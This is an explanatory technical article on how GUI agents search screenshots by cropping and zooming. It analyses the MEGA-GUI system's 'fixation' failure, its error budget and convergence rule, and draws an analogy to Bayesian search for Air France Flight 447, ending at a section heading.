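# Failure modes of iterative visual search in GUI agents: fixation on a wrong region, repeated confident errors and exhausted error budgets

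## How a GUI agent searches a screenshot

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface. It receives a screenshot, then clicks, scrolls and types as a person would. Before it can click anything, it has to turn an instruction such as "open the layers menu" into a pair of screen coordinates. Researchers call this grounding, and the element that the instruction refers to is the target. On large screens, many systems use iterative visual search, in which they predict a point, crop the screenshot around it, enlarge the crop and predict again. This often makes clicks more accurate, but the search can also lock onto a conspicuous wrong region and return the same wrong coordinates until it stops. The name for this failure comes from a single case report on a system called MEGA-GUI.

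### Planner and grounding model

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop in which an agent works. The agent gets an observation, normally a screenshot, and issues an action, such as a click at pixel (300, 540). The action changes the state of the computer, and the loop repeats with a new screenshot.

Each turn of that loop involves two jobs. Planning means choosing the next action based on the user's goal and what has happened so far. Grounding means finding the place on the screen where that action should happen. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, define grounding as a mapping from the current screenshot and an instruction for this one step to an executable action. If a user wants to remove the background of a photograph, the planner, usually a general-purpose model, might choose to open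 the layers menu next. It passes that instruction to a grounding model, which returns coordinates such as (412, 33), and the system clicks there. In this split design, the grounding model may never receive the user's goal. Some agents do both jobs in one model and others use separate modules, as Bai, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Efficient GUI Agents*, but the workflow is the same.

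A model can be much better at one of these two skills than the other. When Li, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *ScreenSpot-Pro*, asked GPT-4o for coordinates on screenshots of professional software, it was right 0.8% of the time, but it worked well as a planner that told a specialised grounding model where to look. Grounding also limits what the whole agent can do. Xie and colleagues raised the success rate of general-purpose models on full computer tasks from 5% to 27% by using a better grounding model.

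### Why a single prediction often misses

Targets are small. *AdaGround* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median target in Li and colleagues' collection of professional screenshots measures 24 pixels on its shorter side. On a 4K screen, which is 3840 pixels wide, an icon 24 pixels wide takes up about 0.6% of the width.

The vision-language model that does the grounding cuts the image into patches and turns them into visual tokens. In Qwen3-VL, the openly available model that Wang and colleagues use, one token covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 24-pixel icon shares its token with whatever is next to it.

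Often the icon shrinks further before the model receives it, because many systems cap the number of pixels per image. *MHVF* (2026), which describes a search over several candidate regions, gives the usual scale factor:

s = min(1, √(P / (W × H)))

Here W and H are the width and height of the screenshot and P is the largest number of pixels allowed. With a cap of 1920 × 1080 pixels, a 4K screenshot shrinks to half its width and height, and the icon to 12 pixels. Each pixel of the small image replaces four pixels of the original. The thin strokes that distinguish one toolbar icon from its neighbour blur together, and no later processing of the small image can recover them. An error of one pixel in the small image also becomes an error of two pixels on the real screen.

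*UI-Zoomer* (2026) describes diminishing returns from further training once a target is too small to resolve in an ordinary pass.

Wang and colleagues measured how accuracy depends on target size, counting only images that contained the target. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL was right 34% of the time when the target's shorter side spanned less than half a token, 61% between half a token and one, and 89% between two and three. Part of this difference arises because the smallest targets come mostly from the harder benchmarks. But accuracy also rose on the same tasks after a crop, by 8 to 11 percentage points where the target had spanned less than one token before the crop.

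Target size is only part of the difficulty. Enlarging entire professional screenshots to four times their area changed accuracy by only 0.4 points, while cropping them without enlargement raised it by 8.1 points. Cropping helps in large part because it removes distractors, which are elements that draw the model away from the target by resembling it or standing out. This benefit depends on the crop excluding the distractors and keeping the target.

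### Predict, crop, enlarge, predict again

*Improved GUI Grounding via Iterative Narrowing* (Nguyen, 2024) describes the simplest form of the loop. The model predicts a point on the whole screenshot, and the system crops a smaller window centred on that point. Many papers call this crop the region of interest. The model receives only the crop, with the same instruction, and predicts again. The process repeats for a fixed number of rounds. Nguyen used three rounds and, on landscape screens, halved the width and height of the crop each time.

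The model's answer now refers to the crop, so the system has to convert it back into a position on the full screen. If the crop's top-left corner lies at (x₀, y₀), its width is w and its height is h, and the model answers with fractions u and v of that width and height, then

X = x₀ + u × w
Y = y₀ + v × h

Enlarging the crop changes nothing here, because u and v are fractions. But the corner must be the crop's final one. When a crop would extend past the edge of the screen, Wang and colleagues shift it back inside, which moves its corner.

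Take a 24-pixel icon centred at (3000, 500) on a 4K screen, and suppose the system renders every view at 1920 × 1080 pixels.

| Round | Part of the screen in view | Size of the icon in the view | Model's answer (u, v) | Point on the full screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All of it, 3840 × 2160 | 12 pixels | (0.75, 0.25) | (2880, 540) |
| 2 | 1920 × 1080, corner at (1920, 0) | 24 pixels | (0.55, 0.45) | (2976, 486) |
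| 3 | 960 × 540, corner at (2496, 216) | 48 pixels | (0.525, 0.525) | (3000, 499.5) |

In round 3, for example, X = 2496 + 0.525 × 960 = 3000. The first answer is 120 pixels too far left, the second still misses the icon's edge by 12 pixels, and the third lands on the icon.

This works because the first answer was close to the target. The second view still contains the target if the first answer is off by up to 960 pixels horizontally and 540 vertically, while the third view allows only half as much error. If the first answer instead lands on a distractor at (700, 1600), in the lower left of the screen, the next crop runs from x = 0 to x = 1920 and excludes the icon at x = 3000. A crop centred near the border of the previous one can extend past that border, but here by at most 480 pixels, so it still misses the icon. The search will then end on a wrong point whatever the model answers next.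 The containment rate is the share of tasks in which the final crop still contains the target, and it limits how accurate the last prediction can be.

Cropping can also remove context the model needs. Nguyen shows a page that lists several projects, each with its own star button. The crop kept the buttons but lost the link between each button and its project, and the model picked the wrong button. Nguyen tried to fix this by supplying the whole screenshot along with the crop, but the model often confused the two images and gave coordinates for the wrong one.

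### Searches that only narrow and searches that can widen

Unlike some other searches, Nguyen's loop has no step that enlarges the field of view, so it cannot recover from a bad first answer.

Li and colleagues compared both kinds of search with the same grounding model, OS-Atlas-7B. Two of their methods narrow over three rounds. One divides the image into quarters and keeps the quarter that contains the prediction, and the other is close to Nguyen's. A third, ReGround, crops only once, around the first prediction. The fourth, ScreenSeekeR, can back out of a region. Its planner names both areas that probably contain the target and elements that are likely to be near it. The grounding model locates these, and the system ranks the resulting areas and searches the best one first. If the planner accepts no result from that area, the system tries the next.

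On one task, "delete file or folder", the first prediction fell far from the target. ReGround cropped around it and ended on a file tab in a code editor open in the background. ScreenSeekeR searched the file manager's window, then its toolbar, and found the button. Over the whole benchmark, a single prediction scored 19%, the two narrowing methods 31% and 32%, ReGround 40% and ScreenSeekeR 48%. ScreenSeekeR's lead can't be credited to backing out alone, since it also uses a planner's knowledge of where buttons usually are. ReGround's lead over the narrowing methods is more surprising, because it crops only once and they take three rounds.

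AdaGround, Wang and colleagues' system, zooms in, marks the proposed click with a red circle and asks the same model whether the circle is on the target. Unless the answer is a confident yes, the system returns directly to the whole screenshot, crosses out the rejected point and searches again. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is biased toward a plausible but wrong element, that bias affects every decision the check controls.

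Searching an image by stages is older than GUI agents. Li and colleagues took their quartering method from V*, a 2023 system by Wu and Xie that looks for small objects in images. By 2026 the approach is routine in grounding research. *What Happens Before Decoding?* (2026) treats repeated cropping and zooming as one of the established ways to improve grounding without retraining a model. The variants differ mainly in how they place the crop:

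- *GUI-Lens* (2026) builds a sequence of ever more focused crops and maps the last click back to the screen.
- Liu et al. (2026), in *Zoom to Essence*, place each crop according to the model's internal attention.
- *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trains a model to narrow its own focus.
- *UI-Zoomer* zooms only when repeated predictions suggest that the model is uncertain.

These are research systems, so their number is weak evidence of how many commercial agents search the same way. Each extra round takes time, so Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Forward Beats Two*, built a model that zooms internally, in one pass. It answered 25% to 32% faster than a comparable two-pass search and was slightly more accurate on average.

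### What the benchmarks measure

Three benchmarks supply much of the evidence on these searches. Two of them test grounding alone.

ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot. The screenshots come from three operating systems and 23 applications, such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB. People with at least five years' experience of the software recorded them during their normal work and drew a box around each target. The average target covers 0.07% of the image. A prediction counts as correct if the predicted point falls inside the box.

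Xie and colleagues took OSWorld-G's 564 examples from screenshots of earlier agents at work. The screens are an ordinary size, at most 1080 pixels high, and Xie and colleagues consider ScreenSpot-Pro's resolutions extreme and rare in everyday computing. The difficulty comes from tasks such as telling apart similar elements in different panels or placing a cursor between two letters. As before, an answer is correct if the point falls in the marked region, except in 54 examples (9.6%) where the screen contains no valid target and only a refusal earns credit. A search that always returns a point therefore fails all 54.

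Both benchmarks score only the final point. A search that misses by two pixels gets the same zero as one that spends every round in the wrong corner of the screen, so the score alone cannot show how often a search stays in the wrong region.

OSWorld tests agents on 369 whole tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. Many use office software, a browser or an image editor, and some span several applications. Each task starts from a prepared state and ends with a script checking the result, such as a saved spreadsheet or the browser's cookies. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent has to say so. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports repairs to some 300 problems, including ambiguous instructions and websites that had changed. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the maintainers have since altered another 10% of the task instructions, which makes scores from different dates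 hard to compare. A successor, *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), has 108 much longer tasks and gives partial credit at an average of 27 checkpoints per task.

### Steps of a search and steps of a task

"Step" has two meanings in this literature. A search step is one prediction on one crop. A task step is one action, such as a click or a keystroke, followed by a new screenshot. A whole search happens within one task step, so an agent that makes 15 clicks and runs three rounds of search for each takes 15 task steps and 45 search steps.

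Each level has its own stopping conditions. Nguyen's search stops after three rounds, and ScreenSeekeR's stops when the planner accepts a result or the search reaches its maximum depth. An OSWorld task ends when the agent declares it done or impossible, or when it runs out of steps. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) adds environment failures, such as a crashed application, to these conditions. The step limit was 15 in the first OSWorld experiments, while *OSWORLD 2.0* allows 150, 300 or 500. In XLANG Lab's 2025 runs, the success rate of OpenAI's o3 varied between 9% and 23% depending on the number of steps allowed.

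The screenshot stays the same during a search, so another round gives the agent only a different view of the same image. A new task step adds information, because the agent receives a fresh screenshot after a wrong click, and the planner can then reword the instruction or use a keyboard shortcut. An agent can therefore finish a task despite a failed search. It can also fail a task in which every search found its target, because the planner chose the wrong targets. Premature termination, which means stopping before the target is found although more steps could have found it, can occur at either level. Allowing more task steps does not increase the number of search rounds within a step.

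## The case report from MEGA-GUI

Kwak and colleagues at Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT services company, introduced MEGA-GUI in a November 2025 paper. It combines several existing models without retraining them, and most of the paper is about how accurate the combination is. A short passage near the end, with a longer version in the appendix, describes three ways the system fails. Kwak and colleagues call the first attentional fixation.

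### Two models for two jobs

MEGA-GUI finds a target in two stages. In the first, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, receives the screenshot and the instruction and predicts a point. The system trims the view towards that point, or widens it if the point lies outside, and repeats this until a crop of about 1000 by 1000 pixels remains. On ScreenSpot-Pro this took an average of 12 predictions per task. In the second stage, GPT-4o rewrites the instruction to be more specific, the system enlarges the crop threefold, and UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to operate interfaces, picks the point to click.

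The two stages suit different models. In the first stage, the final crop contained the target in 89.7% of tasks with Gemini and 82.5% with UI-TARS-72B. In the second stage, when both models worked from the same crops, the whole system's accuracy was 46.9% with Gemini and 73.2% with UI-TARS-72B.

A larger crop is more likely to contain the target, but it also contains more distractors. Kwak and colleagues therefore multiplied the containment rate by the accuracy inside the crop for a range of crop sizes. For the best models, the product levelled off at around 1000 pixels.

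At that size, MEGA-GUI's containment rate on ScreenSpot-Pro was 89.69%. When the crop did contain the target, the final click was right 81.4% of the time. Overall accuracy was 73.18%, higher than any previously published result. The two rates multiply to 73.0%, about three tasks short of the reported total. Crops that cut through a target could explain the gap, because Kwak and colleagues count such a crop as a miss even though a click on the visible part of the target would still be correct. On OSWorld-G the system scored 68.63%.

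### Fixation in the first stage

Kwak and colleagues use the term fixation for a failure that happens while Gemini is narrowing its search of the screen. It affects dense screens with many similar elements. Their example is a layers panel in design software, where the rows look much alike. In this high-confidence error loop, Gemini selects a conspicuous but wrong region and repeatedly returns the same wrong coordinates "with high confidence".

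MEGA-GUI can widen its view, which should help such a search recover. But it also has an error budget, the number of counted errors the search rule allows before it changes its behaviour, which Kwak and colleagues set at five. In their account, the repeated errors use up this budget before the search escapes the loop, so the search ends too early. They conclude that a model's biases can make even a robust search rule fail, and they call for rules that detect when a search has stopped making progress.

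In vision science, "fixation" instead means the eye resting on one point between two rapid movements, which people do several times a second as a normal part of seeing. Findings about human fixations therefore don't apply to MEGA-GUI just because the word is the same. *PVFH-Bench* (2026), which tests how vision-language models answer questions about objects missing from an image, draws the same distinction. It uses "fixation" for a model's persistent return to a visible object that resembles the missing one.

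Alongside that benchmark, the researchers measured the model's internal attention to the lookalike object in 50 matched pairs of images and found that it persisted while the model wrote its answer. The MEGA-GUI paper has no such measurement, so Kwak and colleagues' term "attentional" is their interpretation of a pattern in the coordinates that Gemini returned.

### The two other failures

The second failure is that UI-TARS-72B can have a fixed bias towards certain icons. Kwak and colleagues write that if its training data often used three dots for "settings", it will click three dots even when the instruction and the application call for a gear. This bias repeats an error across tasks, wherever the familiar icon appears, whereas fixation repeats an error across crops within a single search. Kwak and colleagues attribute both failures to a model's built-in biases, so the underlying cause may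 be similar. A better search rule might break a loop in the first stage, but it can't correct a model that picks the wrong icon in the right crop.

The third failure comes from rewriting the instruction. UI-TARS-72B might correctly connect "Save the document" with a floppy-disk icon. But if GPT-4o rewrites this as an instruction to click a button labelled "Save" next to the file name, UI-TARS-72B may look for the literal word, fail to find it and report an error.

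Rewriting the instructions still helps on balance. Without rewriting or enlargement, the system scored 65.59% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Rewriting raised this to 70.84%, a net gain of about 83 tasks, and enlarging the crop added the remaining 2.34 points. We can't tell from the net gain how many tasks rewriting spoiled. In a smaller trial on 100 tasks, prompting GPT-4o to be specific and unambiguous raised the score by three points on ordinary crops but not at all on enlarged ones. Those three points are only three tasks, so the result is at most a hint that extra precision stops helping once the image is clear.

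### What the account leaves out

Kwak and colleagues don't say how many searches ended in fixation, how many failures they inspected or how they chose them. They also don't print the crop and predicted point from each round of even one search. Such a record would show whether the coordinates stayed the same, whether the target was still in view, and what the search rule did next. At 12 predictions per task, the run on ScreenSpot-Pro produced about 19,000 predictions, more than enough to count cases of fixation. Kwak and colleagues have published their code and the final crops, so other researchers could repeat the run and record each round.

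Other failure analyses include more evidence that readers can check. *MatToolBench* (2026), a test of agents on materials-science software, includes screenshots from a failed run and an estimate that about 30% of the inspected GUI runs contained a grounding error. *ZoomLynx* (2026), which trains a model to zoom into photographs of everyday scenes, has a category close to fixation, the repeated crop, in which the model requests the same region again. A score for unnecessary requests reveals these repeats. Its tests exclude graphical interfaces, so they give no rate for GUI agents, but a similar definition could be applied to MEGA-GUI's searches.

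"High confidence" may describe only the repetition, since Kwak and colleagues report neither a probability for the wrong coordinates nor a rating by the model of its own certainty. Repetition alone is weak evidence of confidence, because a model that runs with little randomness will give the same answer to the same image whether or not it is close to choosing another. If the crop changed between rounds and the point on the full screen stayed the same, that would be a stronger sign of a preference for that spot, though still not a measure of confidence.

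A search can also fail without any unusual attachment to a region if its first guess is wrong, because refining one prediction may leave other possible targets unexplored, as *MHVF* points out. *Spatially Stable GUI Grounding via Zoom Consistency Loss* reports almost the opposite problem from controlled experiments, finding that models understand what the target looks like but can't keep a stable focus on cluttered, high-resolution screens. Both problems can cause a search to miss the target, and results without trajectories don't show which one occurred.

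### An upper limit on how often it happens

The published figures do give an upper limit. The final crop missed the target in 163 of the 1,581 tasks (10.31%), and the misses in Kwak and colleagues' breakdown by screen resolution also add up to 163. If every correct click came from a crop that contained the whole target, the tasks divide as follows.

| Outcome on ScreenSpot-Pro | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
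| The crop missed the target | 163 | 10.3% |
| The crop contained the target, but the click was wrong | 261 | 16.5% |
| The click was right | 1,157 | 73.2% |

The 163 cases include every fixation that made MEGA-GUI lose its target. Fixation could account for most of them or very few, because a search can also lose its target through one bad early guess or a misunderstood instruction. The larger loss, 16.5 percentage points, came after the first stage had succeeded. If the first stage never lost a target and UI-TARS-72B remained right 81.4% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 73.2% to 81.4%. Eliminating fixation would therefore have raised MEGA-GUI's accuracy on this benchmark by about eight points at most, and probably less.

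The crop lost the target in 70 of 351 tasks (20%) on 4K and larger screens, compared with 36 of 687 (5%) on screens up to 2560 pixels wide. Large screens may hold more repeated elements, which would fit the description of fixation. The crop's size relative to the screen could also explain the difference. A 1000 × 1000 pixel crop covers almost half of a 1920 × 1080 screen but only 12% of a 4K screen, so the same wrong guess is much more likely to exclude the target on the larger screen.

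The limit of 163 also leaves out fixations that did no harm in the first stage. In the paper's own example, the search locks onto the wrong row of a layers panel. If the right row is 100 pixels away, a 1000-pixel crop around the wrong row will usually contain both, so the first stage counts as a success and UI-TARS-72B may still pick the right one. Fixation may therefore often go unrecorded in such cases. The example is also fairly narrow, because Li and colleagues took 82 of their 1,581 tasks from Photoshop and Illustrator, and not all of those involve the layers panel. However, Kwak and colleagues' description covers any dense screen with repeated elements, so 82 cannot replace 163 as the limit.

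On OSWorld-G, the crop missed the target in 34 of the 510 tasks with a target (6.7%). The limit also depends heavily on the model. When Kwak and colleagues used CUA, OpenAI's model for operating computers, for the first stage, the search lost the target in 40% of ScreenSpot-Pro tasks. CUA could therefore have fixated far more often, but the figures don't show whether it did.

### Models from mid-2025

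All these figures are for models from mid-2025 or earlier. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro's successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, the same month as the MEGA-GUI paper (*Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, 2025).

Single models have since scored higher than the whole MEGA-GUI system. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports ScreenSpot-Pro scores without tools of 76.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.3% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. *GroundAnything* (2026) gives a similar figure for GPT-6 Astra, 93.17%. At 92.7%, GPT-6 Astra gets about 115 tasks wrong, fewer than the 163 in which MEGA-GUI lost the target before UI-TARS-72B saw the crop.

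A current model in Gemini's place would probably make a better first guess and lose fewer targets. Its accuracy on whole screenshots does not show what it would do after a wrong guess, when it must guess again from a crop chosen by the search rule.

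## What the search rule does when the model repeats a wrong answer

A search rule determines which crop the model receives next and when the search stops. The appendix to *MEGA-GUI* (Kwak, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) gives the system's rule in pseudocode and lists its settings, so we can work out what happens when the model keeps returning the same wrong point. If the model returns the same point on the screen from the start, the search uses none of its error budget and stops after three predictions, because the rule treats three nearby answers as a sign of success. This outcome doesn't match Kwak and colleagues' own explanation of fixation.

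### The rule and its settings

The search begins with the whole screenshot as the crop, an error count of zero and an empty list of past predictions. It then repeats these steps:

1. The search stops if the crop's longer side is 1,000 pixels or less. It also stops under the convergence rule, which applies when the latest point on the list lies within 50 pixels of each of the two points before it.
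2. Otherwise, the model receives the crop and the instruction and predicts a point.
3. If the point lies inside the crop, the system adds it to the list and zooms in by 10%, moving in the edges farthest from the point. For a point in the right half of the crop, it moves the left edge.
4. If the point lies outside the crop, which makes it an out-of-bounds prediction, the system adds one to the error count. It zooms out by 5% after each of the first four errors. From the fifth error onwards it zooms in by 10% instead, trimming all four sides equally.

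The error count never resets, even after good predictions. Kwak and colleagues chose this to penalise a model that alternates between correct and incorrect regions. Errors also don't interrupt convergence. Kwak and colleagues describe the three nearby points as consecutive, but in the pseudocode an out-of-bounds prediction is never added to the list, so the points before and after it still count as consecutive.

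The pseudocode doesn't define exactly what the percentages apply to, so the calculations below assume that each zoom multiplies the crop's width and height by 0.9 or 1.05. It also doesn't specify whether the list of points keeps duplicates. It probably does, because a comment calls the list ordered, but the pseudocode adds points with the set union symbol. A strict set would store three identical points only once, and the convergence rule would then never apply to them.

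### When the wrong point lies inside the crop

In the earlier example, an icon is at (3000, 500) on a 4K screen, with a distractor at (700, 1600). Suppose the model picks the distractor every time.

| Prediction | Horizontal range of the crop | Vertical range of the crop | Is the icon in view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3840 | 0 to 2160 | Yes |
| 2 | 0 to 3456 | 216 to 2160 | Yes |
| 3 | 0 to 3110 | 410 to 2160 | Yes |
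| Search stops | 0 to 2799 | 585 to 2160 | No |

The three points are identical, so the search has converged. The crop is still about 2,800 pixels wide, and the error count is zero. According to the pseudocode, the system may now output a crop centred on the average of the three points. At the usual size of 1000 × 1000 pixels, that crop would run from x = 200 to x = 1200, far from the icon.

A normal zoom-in trims a tenth of the crop from the side farthest from the predicted point, so it never cuts off the point itself. If the model repeats the same point from the first prediction, that point stays inside every crop, wherever it lies, and the third repetition ends the search. MEGA-GUI can recover by zooming out, but it does so only after an out-of-bounds prediction, and a mistake about something visible in the crop doesn't produce one.

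Removing the convergence rule would not by itself fix this search. The crop would keep shrinking around the distractor until it reached the 1,000-pixel limit after 13 predictions. The icon leaves the view after the third prediction, so the ten extra predictions could help only if some fell out of bounds and widened the crop again.

The rule saves model calls by stopping the search early. This is useful because MEGA-GUI took an average of 21.5 seconds per task, mostly because it calls its models one after another over the internet. Kwak and colleagues describe three clustered predictions as "stable and confident", but the rule measures only stability, and only loosely. If the rows of a layers panel are 40 pixels high, a model could alternate between two neighbouring rows and the search would still converge.

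### When the wrong point lies outside the crop

Repeated answers can use up the error budget only if they fall outside the crop, meaning that the model returns coordinates beyond the edges of the image it received. Fixation on a conspicuous element doesn't explain such answers well, because the model receives only the crop, and whatever attracts it should be visible there. Kwak and colleagues interpret out-of-bounds answers as a sign that the model can't find a plausible target in the crop. The model may also be confused about scale and answer as though it had received the whole screenshot.

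The search must also have narrowed somewhere else before the model began repeating its answer. Shrinking a 4K screen to a crop of about 1,600 pixels takes eight or nine in-bounds predictions, and the search would have converged if the last three had been close together at any stage. So the model must have been changing its answer until then.

Suppose that it has reached a 1,600-pixel crop away from the edges of the screen, and now keeps returning a point far outside it.

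| Errors counted so far | Response to each error | Longer side of the crop afterwards, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Zoom out by 5% | 1,680; 1,764; 1,852; 1,945 |
| 5 to 11 | Zoom in by 10% | 1,750; 1,575; 1,418; 1,276; 1,148; 1,034; 930 |

The search stops after eleven predictions with a crop 930 pixels wide. The four zoom-outs widened the crop by a factor of 1.22, which undoes fewer than two zoom-ins. They moved each side edge outwards by about 170 pixels, so a target further away than that never came back into view. The count never resets, so no search can have more than four zoom-outs. Even so, zooming out raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points in Kwak and colleagues' comparisons.

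The forced zoom-ins trim every side equally, so the final crop has the same centre as the 1,600-pixel crop. None of the eleven predictions was at that centre. The final crop is 58% as wide as the 1,600-pixel crop, so it can exclude a target that was in view before the errors began.

A different assumption about the percentages would change these numbers but not the pattern. If a 5% zoom-out moves every edge by 5% and a forced zoom-in moves every edge by 10%, the crop widens to about 2,340 pixels and then shrinks to about 960 after eight predictions.

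Kwak and colleagues give two accounts of what happens once the budget runs out. In their failure analysis, repeated errors exhaust the budget and end the search prematurely, but in their pseudocode, the fifth error forces a zoom-in and the search continues. The two may have much the same effect, since every prediction after the fifth error shrinks the crop, whether it falls inside or outside, and the search cannot widen again. The published code would show which version produced the results.

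### How often searches stopped early

Kwak and colleagues report how many predictions each model made per search on ScreenSpot-Pro, which roughly indicates how often the convergence rule applied. GTA1-7B is a small model trained for grounding, and Qwen-VL-2.5-72B is a larger general-purpose model.

| First-stage model | Average predictions per search | Containment rate |
|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 4.62 | 81.1% |
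| Qwen-VL-2.5-72B | 4.71 | 85.0% |
| UI-TARS-72B | 6.47 | 82.5% |
| CUA | 9.87 | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.15 | 89.7% |

A search that never converges has to narrow to a width of 1,000 pixels. If each step cuts the width by 10%, that takes seven predictions on a screen 1,920 pixels wide, nine at 2,560 pixels and 13 at 3,840, plus more for any errors. Given the mix of screens in ScreenSpot-Pro, the average would be at least 11.2 predictions if no searches converged. GTA1-7B, Qwen-VL-2.5-72B and UI-TARS-72B averaged fewer than seven, so many of their searches must have converged early.

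We can also calculate the minimum share of searches that ended through the convergence rule, which is 72% for GTA1-7B, 70% for Qwen-VL-2.5-72B and 45% for UI-TARS-72B. These figures account for the three predictions that a converged search still needs. They also assume that all the savings came from the largest screens, where stopping early saves the most.

When Kwak and colleagues raised the zoom-in rate from 10% to 30%, Gemini's average number of predictions fell from 12.15 to 6.61, but Qwen-VL-2.5-72B's fell only from 4.71 to 3.95. This fits the explanation above, because Qwen's searches usually end once three answers agree and so can't get much shorter.

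All six models that Kwak and colleagues tested on OSWorld-G averaged fewer than six predictions, although a search that doesn't converge needs seven on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. This evidence is weaker because they don't break down OSWorld-G's screen sizes and a screen 1,280 pixels wide would need only three.

Early stopping was usually harmless. GTA1-7B lost the target in 19% of its searches, so most of its early stops must have been in the right area. The averages don't show how many targets were lost because of three identical wrong answers, or how many of those would have been recovered with more predictions. Gemini made the most predictions and lost the fewest targets, but the models differ in many other ways. CUA made about ten predictions per search and still lost 40% of the targets, the clearest exception to any link between long searches and success. Repeated out-of-bounds predictions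 or answers that wandered around the screen could explain this.

The prediction counts for Gemini, the model in the case report, give some support to Kwak and colleagues' account of the error budget. Gemini averaged 17.5 predictions on 4K screens. A search takes 13 without errors and at most 19 with all four zoom-outs, so the average search probably included about three zoom-outs. Out-of-bounds predictions must therefore have been common on these screens, though we can't tell from the averages whether Gemini kept returning the same point. It also seems to have converged early at times, since it averaged 6.9 predictions on 2160 × 1440 screens, where a search needs eight.

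On 11 tasks with screens 6,016 pixels wide, Gemini averaged 26.1 predictions, but this reading of the pseudocode allows at most 23. The program that Kwak and colleagues ran must have differed from this reading, so the estimates above are approximate.

### Independent and repeated errors

The convergence rule relies on agreement between predictions. How much that agreement is worth depends on whether the model's errors are independent.

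Suppose a model finds the target 70% of the time. If three attempts are independent, all three fail 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the model instead repeats its first answer every time, the two extra attempts don't help, and the failure rate stays at 30%.

The effect on agreement is even larger. Suppose that when the model is wrong, it picks one of ten distractors at random. With independent attempts, all three answers are correct 34.3% of the time and all three pick the same distractor about 0.03% of the time, so three matching answers are right more than 99.9% of the time. But if the model always repeats its first answer, the three always match, and they are right only 70% of the time. The convergence rule can't distinguish these two cases.

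Real models fall somewhere in between. *GroundCascade* (Phoulady and Phoulady, 2026) compared two predictions by the same grounding model, Indeed-UI-32B, on each ScreenSpot-Pro task. The model first predicted a point on the full screenshot, then another on a crop half as wide and half as high, centred on the first point. The predictions counted as agreeing if they differed by no more than 1% of the screen's width and height.

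| The two predictions | Tasks | Share in which the second was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 1,191 | 9.8% |
| Disagreed | 390 | 40.3% |

Agreement was a useful signal, but 117 of the 274 wrong second predictions (43%) agreed with the first. GroundCascade consults another model only when the two predictions disagree, so it did not catch these 117 errors.

Their counts also show that the two attempts were far from independent. The first prediction was wrong in 416 tasks and the second in 274. Both were wrong in 232 tasks, compared with the roughly 72 expected if the errors had been independent. In about half of those 232, the model returned nearly the same wrong point twice, and in the rest it returned two different wrong points.

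Repeated attraction to a distractor is only one possible reason for this. Some tasks are harder than others for any model, so errors can coincide even if the model does not favor a particular spot. If the first prediction was far off, the crop may also have excluded the target. Phoulady and Phoulady's test used two predictions on fixed crops instead of MEGA-GUI's longer search, but it shows that many wrong answers stay in the same place after a small change of view.

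### What a search with memory would do

Bayesian search theory, a branch of statistics used to look for lost ships and aircraft, offers a standard way to learn from a failed attempt. Suppose the target is in a region with probability p, and a look there would find it with probability q if it were present. After a look that finds nothing, the probability that the target is there becomes

p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

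If a region has a 60% chance of containing the target and a look has an 80% chance of finding the target if it is there, one failed look lowers the region's probability to 0.6 × 0.2 / 0.52, or 23%. Every other region becomes more likely. If the second most likely region started at 30%, it rises to 58%, and the searcher should look there next.

This calculation shows how to leave a conspicuous region without ruling it out, and when to look there again. If a look has only a 34% chance of success, as with the smallest targets in Wang and colleagues' tests, one failure lowers the region's probability from 60% to only 50%. The region would still be the most likely place, so a closer look there would make sense.

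In the formula, q is the chance that the next look succeeds, given everything that has happened so far. If a second look is certain to fail for the same reason as the first, its q is zero and it gives no new information. A searcher who wrongly treats the two looks as independent will lower the region's probability twice and may abandon the right place.

#### The search for Air France Flight 447

This problem affected the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009. Ships spent 31 days listening for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. Two sonar searches also failed. In 2010, French accident investigators asked search analysts to combine all the evidence into a probability map.

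In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) represented the possible locations of the wreck with 75,000 points of equal weight. For each failed search, they multiplied each point's weight by the probability that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the weights to add up to one.

The two beacons sat close to each other in the aircraft, so their failures may not have been independent. Stone and colleagues estimated that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash, and that a ship passing close enough had a 90% chance of detecting a working one. The chance of detecting at least one beacon was then 92% if they failed independently, but only 72% if they always survived or failed together. Stone and colleagues averaged the two figures, counting the shared-failure case three times as heavily, and got 77%. Areas that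 the ships had covered therefore kept 23% of their weight, compared with 8% if the failures had been independent.

Stone and colleagues made a similar allowance for the first six days of searching the ocean's surface, when aircraft and ships found no debris. They assumed a 70% chance that the entire surface search had been ineffective for some unknown reason, because multiplying the chance of a miss over many flights would have almost ruled out some areas. The failed search could then reduce a point's weight by at most 30% before rescaling.

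Because they still doubted the beacons, they also produced a map that assumed both had failed. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after one week of searching, in a high-probability part of that map. The listening ships had thoroughly covered the same area almost two years earlier. Investigators recovered one of the beacons and found that it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), points out that the search would have missed the wreck if the team had ruled out that area.

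#### Why MEGA-GUI cannot make this update

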